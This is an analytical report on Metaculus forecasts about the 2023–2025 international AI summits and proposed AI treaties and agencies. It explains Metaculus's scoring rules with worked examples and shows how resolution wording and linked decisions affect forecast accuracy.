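# Metaculus forecasts on the AI summits and on international AI agreements, 2023–2025

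## The three summits and how Metaculus scores a forecast

Metaculus is a public forecasting website founded by two scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin. Its users enter probabilities for future events directly, rather than buying and selling as traders on a prediction market do. The site combines these probabilities into a single figure and scores everyone who took part after the event. Between 2023 and 2025, some of its questions concerned the international summits on artificial intelligence at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Others asked whether governments would go on to create an AI treaty, an international AI agency or more AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

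Many of these questions drew only a few dozen forecasters, and some of the best scores on them mean very little. Explaining why requires the basic facts of the summits and a fair amount of detail about Metaculus's rules.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. On the opening day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models (UK government, 2023).

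South Korea and the United Kingdom cohosted the second summit, partly online, on 21–22 May 2024. Its main text was the Seoul Declaration. Sixteen AI developers also signed voluntary safety commitments there, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a survey by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also describes a statement of intent by 10 countries and the EU to link their AI safety institutes in a network.

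France hosted the third summit on 10–11 February 2025, and it produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts the number of signatories at 61 countries and regional blocs, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

None of these declarations legally binds a state. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect another declaration while giving a treaty almost no chance, and a record on questions about declarations does not carry over to questions about treaties, or the reverse.

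### A question from proposal to outcome

Any logged-in user can propose a Metaculus question, though staff write many of the questions. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. Once forecasting opens, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question, because new wording can change what existing forecasts mean.

Forecasters predict whether an event will meet the resolution criteria, the written rules that determine which events count as Yes and which as No. Metaculus likens these rules to a legal contract. The background paragraphs on the same page are meant to help forecasters and normally don't affect how a question is resolved. Some phrases have a standard meaning across the site. For example, "before 2025" means before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2025.

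Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", with separate answers for 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* covers the same years in almost the same words, but asks whether the two countries will sign such a treaty. A state usually becomes a party only when it ratifies, after signing, and in the United States ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The two countries could therefore sign a treaty several years before becoming parties to it, or sign it and never become parties.

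Both pages are group questions, each with several linked questions that Metaculus resolves and scores separately. Forecasters can answer for one year and skip the rest.

While a question is open, Metaculus displays the community prediction, a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The calculation keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers them from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest). Forecast n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 22 forecasts, the newest weighs about 40 times as much as the oldest. The newest five together hold just over half of the total weight, so if those five people agree, their forecast becomes the community prediction regardless of the other 17.

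This design lets the community prediction follow the news quickly, but it also lets a few new or updated forecasts move the prediction sharply on a small question. Under the current default settings, a forecast expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it, so a late community prediction may include fewer people than the total number of forecasters shown on the page. Metaculus excludes bots unless the page indicates otherwise. For example, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), a question about another question's forecast, included bots and used no recency weights.

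When the deadline passes or the event happens, an administrator resolves the question, which means declaring its outcome. Only administrators can resolve questions or correct an earlier mistake. If they cannot establish what happened, they resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question does not fit them, because its author left a gap or assumed something that proved false, they annul it. Ambiguous and annulled questions are not scored.

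Annulment is routine in conditional pairs, where forecasters answer the same question twice, once assuming that some other event happens and once assuming that it does not. Metaculus ran a pair on whether a US–China AI treaty would follow a US ban or forced sale of the video app TikTok. Eleven people took part, and the community prediction was 1% if the ban or sale happened and 5% if it did not. The condition came true, and Metaculus resolved the first half No and annulled the second, so the accuracy of the 5% forecast cannot be tested.

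Metaculus also annuls yes-or-no questions that lack a workable way to confirm both answers, even if the event does occur. Suppose administrators could confirm a Yes from a news report but could confirm a No only through an impossible amount of research. Experienced users would notice that such questions end in Yes or in annulment, and would raise their forecasts accordingly. This policy bears on summit diplomacy because it is easy to check whether a country signed a document, but much harder to check whether it made a "meaningful" commitment, which depends on how the question defines the word.

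### The Effective Institutions Project series

Several of the summit questions came from Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023). Metaculus began this series on 10 October 2023, three weeks before Bletchley, with an organisation of the same name that studies how to improve the decisions of powerful institutions. The partners drew the questions from the organisation's newsletter, *The Observatory*, and the series had 11 questions by November 2024.

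Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit* asked whether those institutions would enter into "concrete and meaningful" safety commitments, and it attracted 43 forecasters. After the summit, the user RyanBeck (2023) asked in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance* how many of those companies would express an intent to follow a G7 code of conduct. That question attracted 15 forecasters.

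A Metaculus series has a leaderboard but, unlike a tournament, no prize money and no medals of its own. That may partly explain the low turnout, though dull or difficult wording could also explain it.

### The baseline score

For a yes-or-no question the baseline score compares a forecast with a coin toss. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, then

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p).

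This is the formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* with the terms reordered. A forecast of 50% scores 0, because log₂ 0.5 is −1, and complete certainty in the right answer would score 100. In the FAQ's worked figures, which agree with the formula, a forecast of 80% on Yes scores +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No.

Losses are much larger than gains by design. The logarithm makes the score "proper", which means that people get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely will average 28 points by reporting 80%. Exaggerating to 90% lowers the average to 21, and exaggerating to 99% lowers it to −34, because a 99% forecast loses 564 points if the event doesn't happen. Metaculus prefers the logarithm to the other common measure, squared error (the Brier score), because it is more sensitive to differences below 10% and above 90%, where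 most near-term treaty forecasts fall.

The site then averages the score over time. Each forecast counts for as long as it stands, and any period before a person's first forecast scores 0. In an example from Metaculus, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, gives 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps it at 70% on the fourth and moves to 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the final score is their average, +27.

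If the event happens before the scheduled closing date, the remaining days also count as 0. Without this rule, people could raise their scores by forecasting a high chance early, when only a Yes can end the question, and a low chance later.

### The peer score

A baseline score takes no account of how easy the question was. The peer score does so to some extent, by comparing a forecast with everyone else's on the same question:

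peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln G),

where ln is the natural logarithm and G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to the actual outcome. The peer scores of all participants on a question add up to zero, so one person's gain is the others' loss. Metaculus averages this score over time as well. It adopted both scores in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, in place of an older points system.

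The community prediction also gets a peer score, which is usually slightly positive. This is because a median is less erratic than most of the individual forecasts that go into it and usually lies above their geometric mean.

### A score of 98.2

The question of whether the US and China would be party to an AI treaty by 2025 opened on 12 March 2024 and resolved No on 1 January 2025. Metaculus gives the community a baseline score of 98.2 and a peer score of 1.0.

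Solving 98.2 = 100 × (1 + log₂ p) gives log₂ p = −0.018 and p = 0.988, so a constant forecast of about 98.8% No and 1.2% Yes would have earned the community's score. The actual forecast for Yes may have started higher and drifted down. The 1.2% figure fits the 1% that Metaculus displayed in October 2024, while the question was still open.

A score of 98.2 was easy to reach under the formula, even though it is far above the median for yes-or-no questions, which was 17 as of November 2023.

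| Steady probability on Yes | Score if the answer is No | Score if the answer is Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | +68 | −132 |
| 10% | +85 | −232 |
| 5% | +93 | −332 |
| 2% | +97 | −464 |
| 1% | +99 | −564 |

When the question opened, no such treaty existed, and the two governments had less than ten months to negotiate, sign and ratify one. Someone who knew only that treaties take years could have forecast 5%, never updated it, and scored 93. The community's extra knowledge added only about five points. The peer score of 1.0 also indicates that nearly everyone had the same answer, because it means that the community's probability on No was only about 1% higher, in relative terms, than the typical participant's (roughly 98.8% against 97.8%).

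A wrong forecast would have lost far more points. A steady 1% on Yes would have scored about −564 if the two countries had become parties to a treaty at the very end of the year. If they had done so halfway through the period, the score would have been about −282, because the second half would have counted as 0.

### One question and a few forecasters

The score doesn't show whether 1% was the right probability. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 1% chance happen about once in a hundred times, and events they give a 20% chance happen about one time in five. A single No was the likely result whether the true chance was 1%, 5% or 10%.

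Suppose the real chance of an event was 5%. A forecaster who gave 1% would still have beaten one who gave 5% in nineteen cases out of twenty, by about six points each time, but would have lost by 232 points in the twentieth. The 5% forecast comes out ahead by about six points per question on average, but a person who looks at one resolved question will probably see the less accurate forecaster win. Telling the two apart takes a long record. If events with a true chance of 5% are independent, about sixty of them must fail to happen in a row before the run itself has less than a 5% chance of occurring. There have not been sixty resolved questions of this kind about AI diplomacy, and those that have resolved are hardly independent, since better relations between Washington and Beijing would affect many of them at once. Metaculus advises against reading much into scores on individual questions.

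Medians also tend to be steadier with more forecasters, although each additional person helps less than the one before. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a later list of questions, shows 22 forecasters for the treaty question about parties and 26 for the one about signing. These are totals for the whole page, so fewer may have given a figure for 2025. With 22 forecasters, a move from 20% to 16% could reflect new information about arms control, or a few sceptics who happened to log in that week. The second explanation would be much less likely with several hundred forecasters.

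### Old copies of question pages

Much of the evidence about past forecasts comes from stored copies of Metaculus pages. Each copy shows the community prediction at one moment, possibly months before the question closed, while the score covers the whole time the question was open. A displayed 1% can therefore be treated as a closing forecast or an average only if something else on the page shows that it is one.

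A copy's storage date can also mislead readers about the age of its contents. A copy of Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023) stored in September 2025 still advertises a contest with an entry deadline of 31 January 2025, so its contents are probably about eight months older than the storage date. A copy of the question about signing, stored on 22 January 2025, still shows 1% for a treaty before 2025. That deadline had already passed, so it would be a mistake to read the 1% as a forecast made on 22 January.

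Short titles can also be ambiguous. Beside the question on the UK summit, Metaculus lists a related question only as "US-China AI Treaty", with 31 forecasters and one comment. That title could refer to either the question about signing or the one about parties. The comment count matches the question about signing, since the one about parties had three comments.

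## Forecasts on the pledges made at Bletchley and Seoul

Metaculus resolved question 19306, on whether top institutions at the UK summit would make "concrete and meaningful" safety commitments, as No. The stored copy of the page lacks the resolution criteria, the text of the 11 comments and the closing community prediction, so the community's score is unknown.

Metaculus resolved the question as No rather than annulling it or resolving it as Ambiguous, so the criteria probably set a condition that the administrator judged the summit had not met. The summit's results give some idea of what that condition could have been.

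### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they made only modest commitments. They resolved to keep cooperating, to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, and to build "respective risk-based policies" that could differ with each country's circumstances and laws. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but did not require it. The declaration has no budget or deadline, and its only future date is in a line about meeting again in 2024. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU, so a question about the number of supporters would need a cut-off date.

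Six companies had published their safety policies on 27 October, five days before the summit, after a request from the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists them as Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government issued guidance for such policies on the same day, but companies did not have to publish a policy or follow the guidance. Under one of the guidance's proposals, "responsible capability scaling", a company states in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify, and how dangerous a model must become before the company slows or pauses its work.

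Researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Anthropic's policy 82% and Amazon's 58% in *AI safety policies*. Amazon lost points partly because it did not commit to outside audits or consider sharing more information with governments. The policies were still some of the most specific documents connected with the summit, but a strict reader of question 19306 could exclude them because the companies published them before the summit began.

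On the second day, ten countries and the EU agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on a plan for testing new models before and after release. The tests would look for dangers to national security, safety and society, according to the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. China had agreed to the declaration a day earlier but did not join the testing plan, as Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity* notes. The companies took part voluntarily, and the governments left shared testing standards to be worked out in "due course".

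The countries at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His team delivered an interim version less than seven months later, as the Seoul summit began, according to CSIS.

### The word "meaningful"

The British government's own press release contains a good argument for No. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, welcomed voluntary commitments in it but warned that they "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Nobody at Bletchley set a penalty for a company that refused a test or for a government that ignored the declaration. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz thought that the event had so far served a symbolic function, which might still matter if a binding agreement followed. The journalist Meyer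 (2023) was slightly more positive in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, calling the declaration a solid start.

However, the question's title did not require the commitments to be binding. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* argues that a binding text was never on offer and that the summit still made progress. The headline of Time's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* shares an adjective with the Metaculus question. *On the UK Summit*, a long commentary, rates the event a success and finds substance in the companies' safety policies. The later paper *The Future of the AI Summit Series* credits the summits with "concrete commitments from governments and industry", but its examples include the companies' pledges at Seoul, so it is weaker evidence about Bletchley alone.

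These writers largely agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether a promise means much if the people who made it can drop it without consequences. The summit probably came closer to meeting the "concrete" requirement, because the testing plan and the Bengio report each involved a definite task and someone to carry it out. The question most likely resolved No because the results weren't "meaningful", or didn't meet the criteria's definition of that word. A forecaster who foresaw every result of the summit could reasonably have given 70% or 10% depending on that definition, so a bad score here might reflect a misreading of the rules rather than a misjudgement of the diplomacy.

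A later Metaculus question, on whether leading AI labs would have their models evaluated for dangerous behaviour before 2026, was closer to the testing plan. In a copy of RyanBeck's question page from about mid-October 2025, it had 95 forecasters, and the community gave Google DeepMind a 20% chance, Microsoft 4% and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 3%. Google and Microsoft had both joined the testing plan two years earlier. Either few outside testers had examined their models by then, or the question required a stricter kind of evaluation than the plan did, but the title alone isn't enough to tell which.

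### One developer and the G7 Code of Conduct

RyanBeck's own question, number 20526, was how many of the developers that had published safety policies before the UK summit would "express an intent to abide by" the G7 Code of Conduct before 2025. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, announced the Code on 30 October 2023 as a voluntary standard for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its recommended actions include identifying and reducing risks throughout a model's life, protecting systems from theft, setting up ways to report vulnerabilities, and publishing policies on governance and risk.

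Forecasting opened on 11 December 2023 and closed on 31 December 2024. It was a group question with options numbered 1 to 6, which fits the six companies on the British government's list. On 1 January 2025 Metaculus resolved "1" as Yes, meaning it had counted exactly one developer. The stored copies of the page do not identify that developer.

Anthropic is a plausible candidate. It wrote in *Policy recap Q4 2023* that it supported the Code, "which will inform our development and deployment practices". That falls short of a promise to abide by the Code, and an administrator could have ruled either way. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, used stronger language, writing in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI systems* that the Code "commits us to" high standards. Inflection was not one of the six companies on the government's list, but its post refers readers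 to safety work it had published before the summit. Whether Inflection counted depends on whether the criteria used the government's list or any policy a developer had published by then.

A count of one looks low for a voluntary code. Conflict with national law is an unlikely explanation, since Socol de la Osa, a researcher at Hitotsubashi University, found that the Code's principles fit well with the AI rules of the G7 countries. The phrase "express an intent to abide" may explain more, because a company can praise a code, help to write it and answer questions about it without promising to follow it. For example, AI developers advised the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, on a questionnaire for monitoring the Code. The pilot version, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), asks organisations how they identify the risks that the Code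 lists. An answer would describe a company's practices but might not state any intent to follow the Code.

A copy of RyanBeck's page, saved just after forecasting closed, shows a final forecast of 99% on "1" and 0.1% on each of the other five options. This was almost perfect, but by the last days of December 2024 forecasters only had to count the statements that companies had already made. The community prediction from early 2024 would be a much better test of foresight, but no copy from that period has been found. Even that prediction would reflect the views of at most 15 people.

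### The promise at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. According to ITU, they pledged to have testers attack their models in search of weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming, and to protect the models' numerical weights from theft. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, each company also promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France.

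The signatories included all six companies that had published policies before Bletchley. They also included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

The Chinese government was less involved than Zhipu. South Korea and the United Kingdom invited China to the ministerial meeting, as CSIS notes, but not to the leaders' session, where ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. Ministers then issued their own statement. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, 27 countries and the EU signed it, but China did not. If so, a forecaster who had taken China's agreement at Bletchley as a sign that it would sign the next text would have been wrong.

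A search found no Metaculus questions about Seoul, the signatories of the summit texts or China's part in the summits. The framework promise would have made a better forecasting question than anything agreed at Bletchley, because it involved specific companies, a public document and a date.

A count of the frameworks that relies on a single title will miss some, because companies have used several names for them. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, traces the idea to early 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked out what to ask of companies. The first name for such a document was "responsible scaling policy".

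Longterm Wiki reports that 12 of the 16 companies have published a framework, but this figure needs checking against the companies' own documents. The count could mistakenly include frameworks from companies that joined the commitments after the summit. It also does not show how many companies met the February 2025 deadline, because it could include frameworks published later that year.

### A prediction from outside Metaculus

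The 2023 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field, predicted "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". The report's team later judged this correct because the Bletchley and Seoul commitments "remain voluntary and high-level". Both the prediction and the judgment appear in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

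The grade is fair about "voluntary", but "high-level" fits the Bletchley Declaration better than it fits the promise at Seoul to publish a particular kind of document by a particular date. The prediction was also much easier to satisfy than a No on question 19306, because it would have come true even if everyone had called the Bletchley commitments concrete and meaningful, as long as they were voluntary and fairly general.

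It also came without a probability, so no scoring rule can compare it with the Metaculus forecasts. The same team made and graded the prediction, and some of its other grades from that year look generous. The team predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. It marked this correct, citing, among other evidence, a song that reached number 27 in Germany. It also marked correct a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models, noting that the 2024 edition had widened the wording from "acquires" to "acquires or builds".

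The team counted five hits, two partial hits and three misses among the ten predictions from 2023. Over all 69 predictions graded since 2018, the hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The governance prediction was a hit, but it was loosely worded, so it is little evidence of skill at predicting summits.

### How to check a question about a pledge

If Metaculus had asked in May 2024 how many companies would keep the promise they made in Seoul, a forecaster could have checked four things before answering.

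1. Who must act? The original sixteen signatories are a fixed group. "Companies that have signed the commitments" is a group that can grow while the question is open, and each new member changes the odds.
2. What counts as keeping the pledge? Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy at the time of Bletchley, so the criteria should settle whether an existing policy qualifies or the company must publish a new one. They should also cover drafts, and frameworks that never state when the company would stop. A good way to test the criteria is to apply them to a borderline document. If two careful readers would reach different answers, a forecast of 99% is too confident however likely the event seems.
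3. By when? "By the summit in France" could mean before the opening on 10 February 2025 or before the close on 11 February. Companies often publish at the last moment, so a day could change the count.
4. Who decides, and on what evidence? The criteria can direct the administrator to the companies' websites, to a government list or to an outside organisation's count, and these may disagree. If the page leaves the choice open, it is worth asking for a ruling in the comments early, while there is still time to change the forecast.

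## Forecasting whether the US and the UK would sign in Paris

A search found no Metaculus question on whether the United States, the United Kingdom or China would sign the statement at the Paris summit, how many countries would sign it, or what companies would pledge there.

The US and the UK signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul but refused to sign the one in Paris. Much of the evidence that they would refuse was public before the summit opened, so Paris is a good case for working out what a careful forecast would have looked like.

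### The text and its signatories

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, competition between developers, good jobs and environmental sustainability. It contains few concrete measures. Nine countries founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on AI's effects on work. A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI.

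The Paris text gives safety one short paragraph, which praises Bletchley and Seoul and notes the voluntary commitments made there. Governments at Seoul had agreed to work out at what point a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. *Leaked*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points out that the Paris text neither mentions such thresholds nor plans for them.

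The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, including China, India, Japan and all 27 members of the EU. It includes 22 of the 28 countries that originally agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The other six are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. A country can be missing because it objected, because it sent nobody who could sign, or because it hadn't decided yet. "Will Israel sign?" would resolve No in all of these cases, whereas "Will Israel refuse to sign?" would resolve Yes only with evidence of a refusal.

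### Why the two countries refused

A spokesman for the prime minister said the same day that Britain had not signed because the text "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States.

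Ministers continued to give this explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 7 March, Clark (2025) said the UK had agreed with much of the text and tried to negotiate the rest. She added that the UK had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on the workforce. In a July letter, another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the objections about governance and security.

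The United States gave no official explanation for not signing, according to Al Jazeera's *Paris AI summit*. The closest thing to one is Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). But the statement imposes no regulation, so the speech explains the administration's general attitude better than its objection to this text.

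*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a *Times* report that the US had demanded a text with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement does not mention existential risk, but it discusses the environment and refers to the UN several times, so if the report is right, France met one of the three demands. CSIS also reports that the US disliked the language on inclusivity and diversity.

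Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), of the regulatory news service MLex, mention a theory that the UK sided with the US to keep Washington engaged, but no official has confirmed it. The British complaint about national security is at least consistent with the text, which barely covers the subject.

### Fifty-seven, 58, 60 or 61

News reports disagree about the number of signatories, partly because the French presidency's list includes Estonia twice, so its 58 numbered entries name only 57 countries. The Canadian list removes the second Estonia and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58.

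| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 57 | States on the French list of 11 February |
| 58 | States on the Canadian list |
| 60 | The same 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| 61 | "Countries", in reports that cite the French presidency |
| 72 | Everyone on the French list, including companies and research institutes |

Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, put the number of signatories at 57, and Al Jazeera gives 60 but calls them all countries. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes its figure to the French presidency, while CSIS describes the same 61 as "countries and regional blocs". Neither published list has 61 states. The European Commission is on line 61 of the French list, which may explain the number or may be a coincidence.

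The presidency said on 11 February that more countries might sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

Suppose Metaculus had asked whether at least 60 countries would sign, and a forecaster had steadily given 90%. The forecaster's baseline score would have been +85 if the administrator relied on a news report of 61 countries, and −232 if the administrator counted the states on either official list. A usable question would have to specify whether the EU and the African Union count, which list to use, and the date on which the administrator will check it.

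### What forecasters could have known

Before the American election of November 2024, the record suggested that both countries would sign in Paris. Both had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and a non-binding text commits a government to little. The record was better evidence about the US than about the UK, though, because the UK had hosted the first summit and cohosted the second, and a government rarely refuses to sign a text from a summit it helped to organise. Paris was the first summit in the series where the UK had to decide whether to sign another host's text.

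The change of administration on 20 January 2025 should have lowered the chance of a US signature considerably, because both earlier US signatures came from President Biden's government. Its effect on the UK was smaller and indirect. Some people already saw American participation as uncertain. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a January post by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, named renewed engagement by the US and China as a goal.

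By 4 February it was known that Vance would attend (Fortune, 2025). This justified only a small increase in the probability that the US would sign. Sending the vice president suggests some interest in the event, and a public refusal is more awkward with him present, but he might equally have been going to object.

The leaked draft, dated 30 January and published by Transformer in the week before the summit, was much more informative. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told the newsletter that signing a similar final text would not be in the new US administration's interests. He added that if the US did not sign, the UK "should strongly consider also declining". Transformer thought the US was unlikely to sign.

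Bradley gave an opinion on what the governments should do, which is weaker evidence than a report of what they planned. But the leak showed forecasters the wording the US would have to accept, including "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title. This should have moved the US forecast strongly towards refusal. It should also have raised the forecast probability of a British refusal and given forecasters a reason to treat the two decisions as connected.

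France could still change the draft, which was a reason for caution, but this became less likely as the summit approached. All the EU governments had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). A substantial rewrite after that would probably have needed their approval again. Few forecasters are likely to have seen this notice, but any who had should have raised their estimate of the chance of a US refusal a little further. The published statement matched the leaked draft almost word for word.

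On 10 February, the summit's first day, the American objections became public. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the same day that the UK "was in negotiations" and called the US an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Forecasters should then have considered a US refusal very likely. They should also have raised their probability of a British refusal, because a government that is content with a text has usually stopped negotiating by the time the summit opens.

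Both refusals were in the news on 11 February, so the most useful community predictions to compare would have been those of 3 February, before the leak, and 9 February, after it.

### Two linked decisions

Bradley's remark would have mattered if a question had asked whether *both* countries would refuse. Multiplying the probabilities of the two refusals gives the right answer only if the decisions are independent, a condition that is easy to overlook.

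The following numbers are an illustration and not anyone's actual forecast. Say the US refuses with probability 60%. If it does, the UK refuses with probability 40%, and if the US signs, the UK refuses with probability only 3%. The chance that both refuse is then

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%.

The overall chance of a British refusal, whatever the US does, is

0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.252, or about 25%.

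Multiplying the two overall figures gives 0.60 × 0.252, or about 15%, which is the wrong probability for the pair even though the figure for each country is correct.

| Outcome | Decisions linked | Decisions treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 24% | 15% |
| Only the US refuses | 36% | 45% |
| Only the UK refuses | 1% | 10% |
| Both sign | 39% | 30% |

Both countries refused to sign, so a steady forecast of 24% would have earned a baseline score of about −106 and a steady 15% about −173. Both scores are poor, but treating the two decisions as independent, as the 15% forecast did, lowered the score by 67 points. If at least one country had signed, the 15% forecast would have scored about 16 points higher than the 24% forecast. Assuming that 24% was the true probability, the 24% forecast, which treats the decisions as linked, scores about four points higher on average.

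Because the two decisions are linked, news about one country should also change the forecast for the other. If forecasters learn that the US will refuse, they should raise the chance of a British refusal from 25% to 40%. If they learn first that the UK will refuse, they should raise the chance of an American refusal from 60% to about 95%, since in this example the UK almost never refuses alone. Even if the British denial that the UK was following the US is entirely true, the decisions are still linked for a forecaster, because two governments that independently dislike the same text will also tend to refuse together.

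The 3% chance of a British refusal after a US signature is the easiest of these figures to dispute. The two countries seem to have wanted different things. The UK asked for more on security, while the US reportedly wanted existential risk left out. France might have won over the Americans with changes that the British liked even less. If the 3% were 20%, the overall chance of a British refusal would be 32%, and treating the decisions as independent would give a 19% chance that both countries refused. A forecaster who made that mistake would lose about 32 points instead of 67.

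Metaculus could have tested part of this reasoning with a conditional pair of questions on the British decision. The question that assumed a US refusal would have resolved Yes, and the 40% forecast would have scored −32. Metaculus would have annulled the other question because the US did not sign, so the disputed 3% estimate would have remained untested.

### The signatures in Delhi

India hosted the next summit in Delhi in February 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the declaration there, as did China.

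The US signature in Delhi makes Paris look more like an exception than a lasting change, at least for signatures. Donald Trump was president both times, so his return to office cannot by itself explain the refusal in Paris. The wording and circumstances must have mattered too. A forecaster who had concluded from Paris that this administration would not sign any joint statement on AI would have done badly on Delhi.

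Each country has now signed at three of the four summits, which suggests a starting forecast of roughly 75% for the next one, due in Geneva in 2027. Four summits are too few to put much weight on that figure, and forecasters should be ready to revise it substantially in either direction if a draft leaks.

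## Forecasts of a treaty, an international agency and safety institutes

Summit declarations do not bind the governments that sign them. Metaculus also asked about steps that would be harder to reverse: a treaty between the United States and China, an international agency to oversee AI, and a new organisation for AI safety.

The table gives the community predictions from stored copies of the pages. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. "Transformative" AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

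| Event | Deadline | Date of copy | Forecasters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China are party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" | 2030 | October 2024 | not shown | 20% |
| | | December 2024 | not shown | 20% |
| | | July 2025 | not shown | 19% |
| | | October 2025 | 22 | 16% |
| US and China sign such a treaty | Before 2030 | January 2025 | 19 | 35% |
| | | October 2025 | 26 | 26% |
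| "US-China AI Treaty" (probably the signing question) | 2030 | June 2026 | 31 | 12% |
| US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI | Before 2030 | June 2026 | 110 | 5% |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
| An agency like the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, oversees transformative AI | Before 2030 | Undated, early | 69 | 50% |
| | | June 2026 | 86 | 42% |
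| | | June 2026 | 87 | 47% |
| A new AI safety organisation has at least three G7 members | Before 2029 | September 2025 | 34 | 46% |
| | | October 2025 | 44 | 40% |
| | | Stored July 2026, probably older | 86 | 35% |
| | | June 2026 | 90 | 49% |

The stored copies do not include the resolution criteria for any of these questions, so comparisons between them rely on the titles. This is a serious limitation, particularly for the agency question.

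### Which treaty question stood at 12%

The 12% figure appears among the related questions on the Metaculus page for *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years*. Its short title there, "US-China AI Treaty", is ambiguous, but the probabilities and the comment count suggest that it refers to the signing question.

In October 2025 the Metaculus forecasts on the signing question were 26% for 2030, 40% for 2035 and 50% for 2040. In June 2026 Metaculus showed 12%, 36% and 45%. If the June 2026 figures are for the same question, all three forecasts fell, as expected when months pass without a treaty. If they are for the question about being party to a treaty, the 2030 forecast fell from 16% to 12% while the 2035 forecast rose from 25% to 36%, which is possible but harder to explain.

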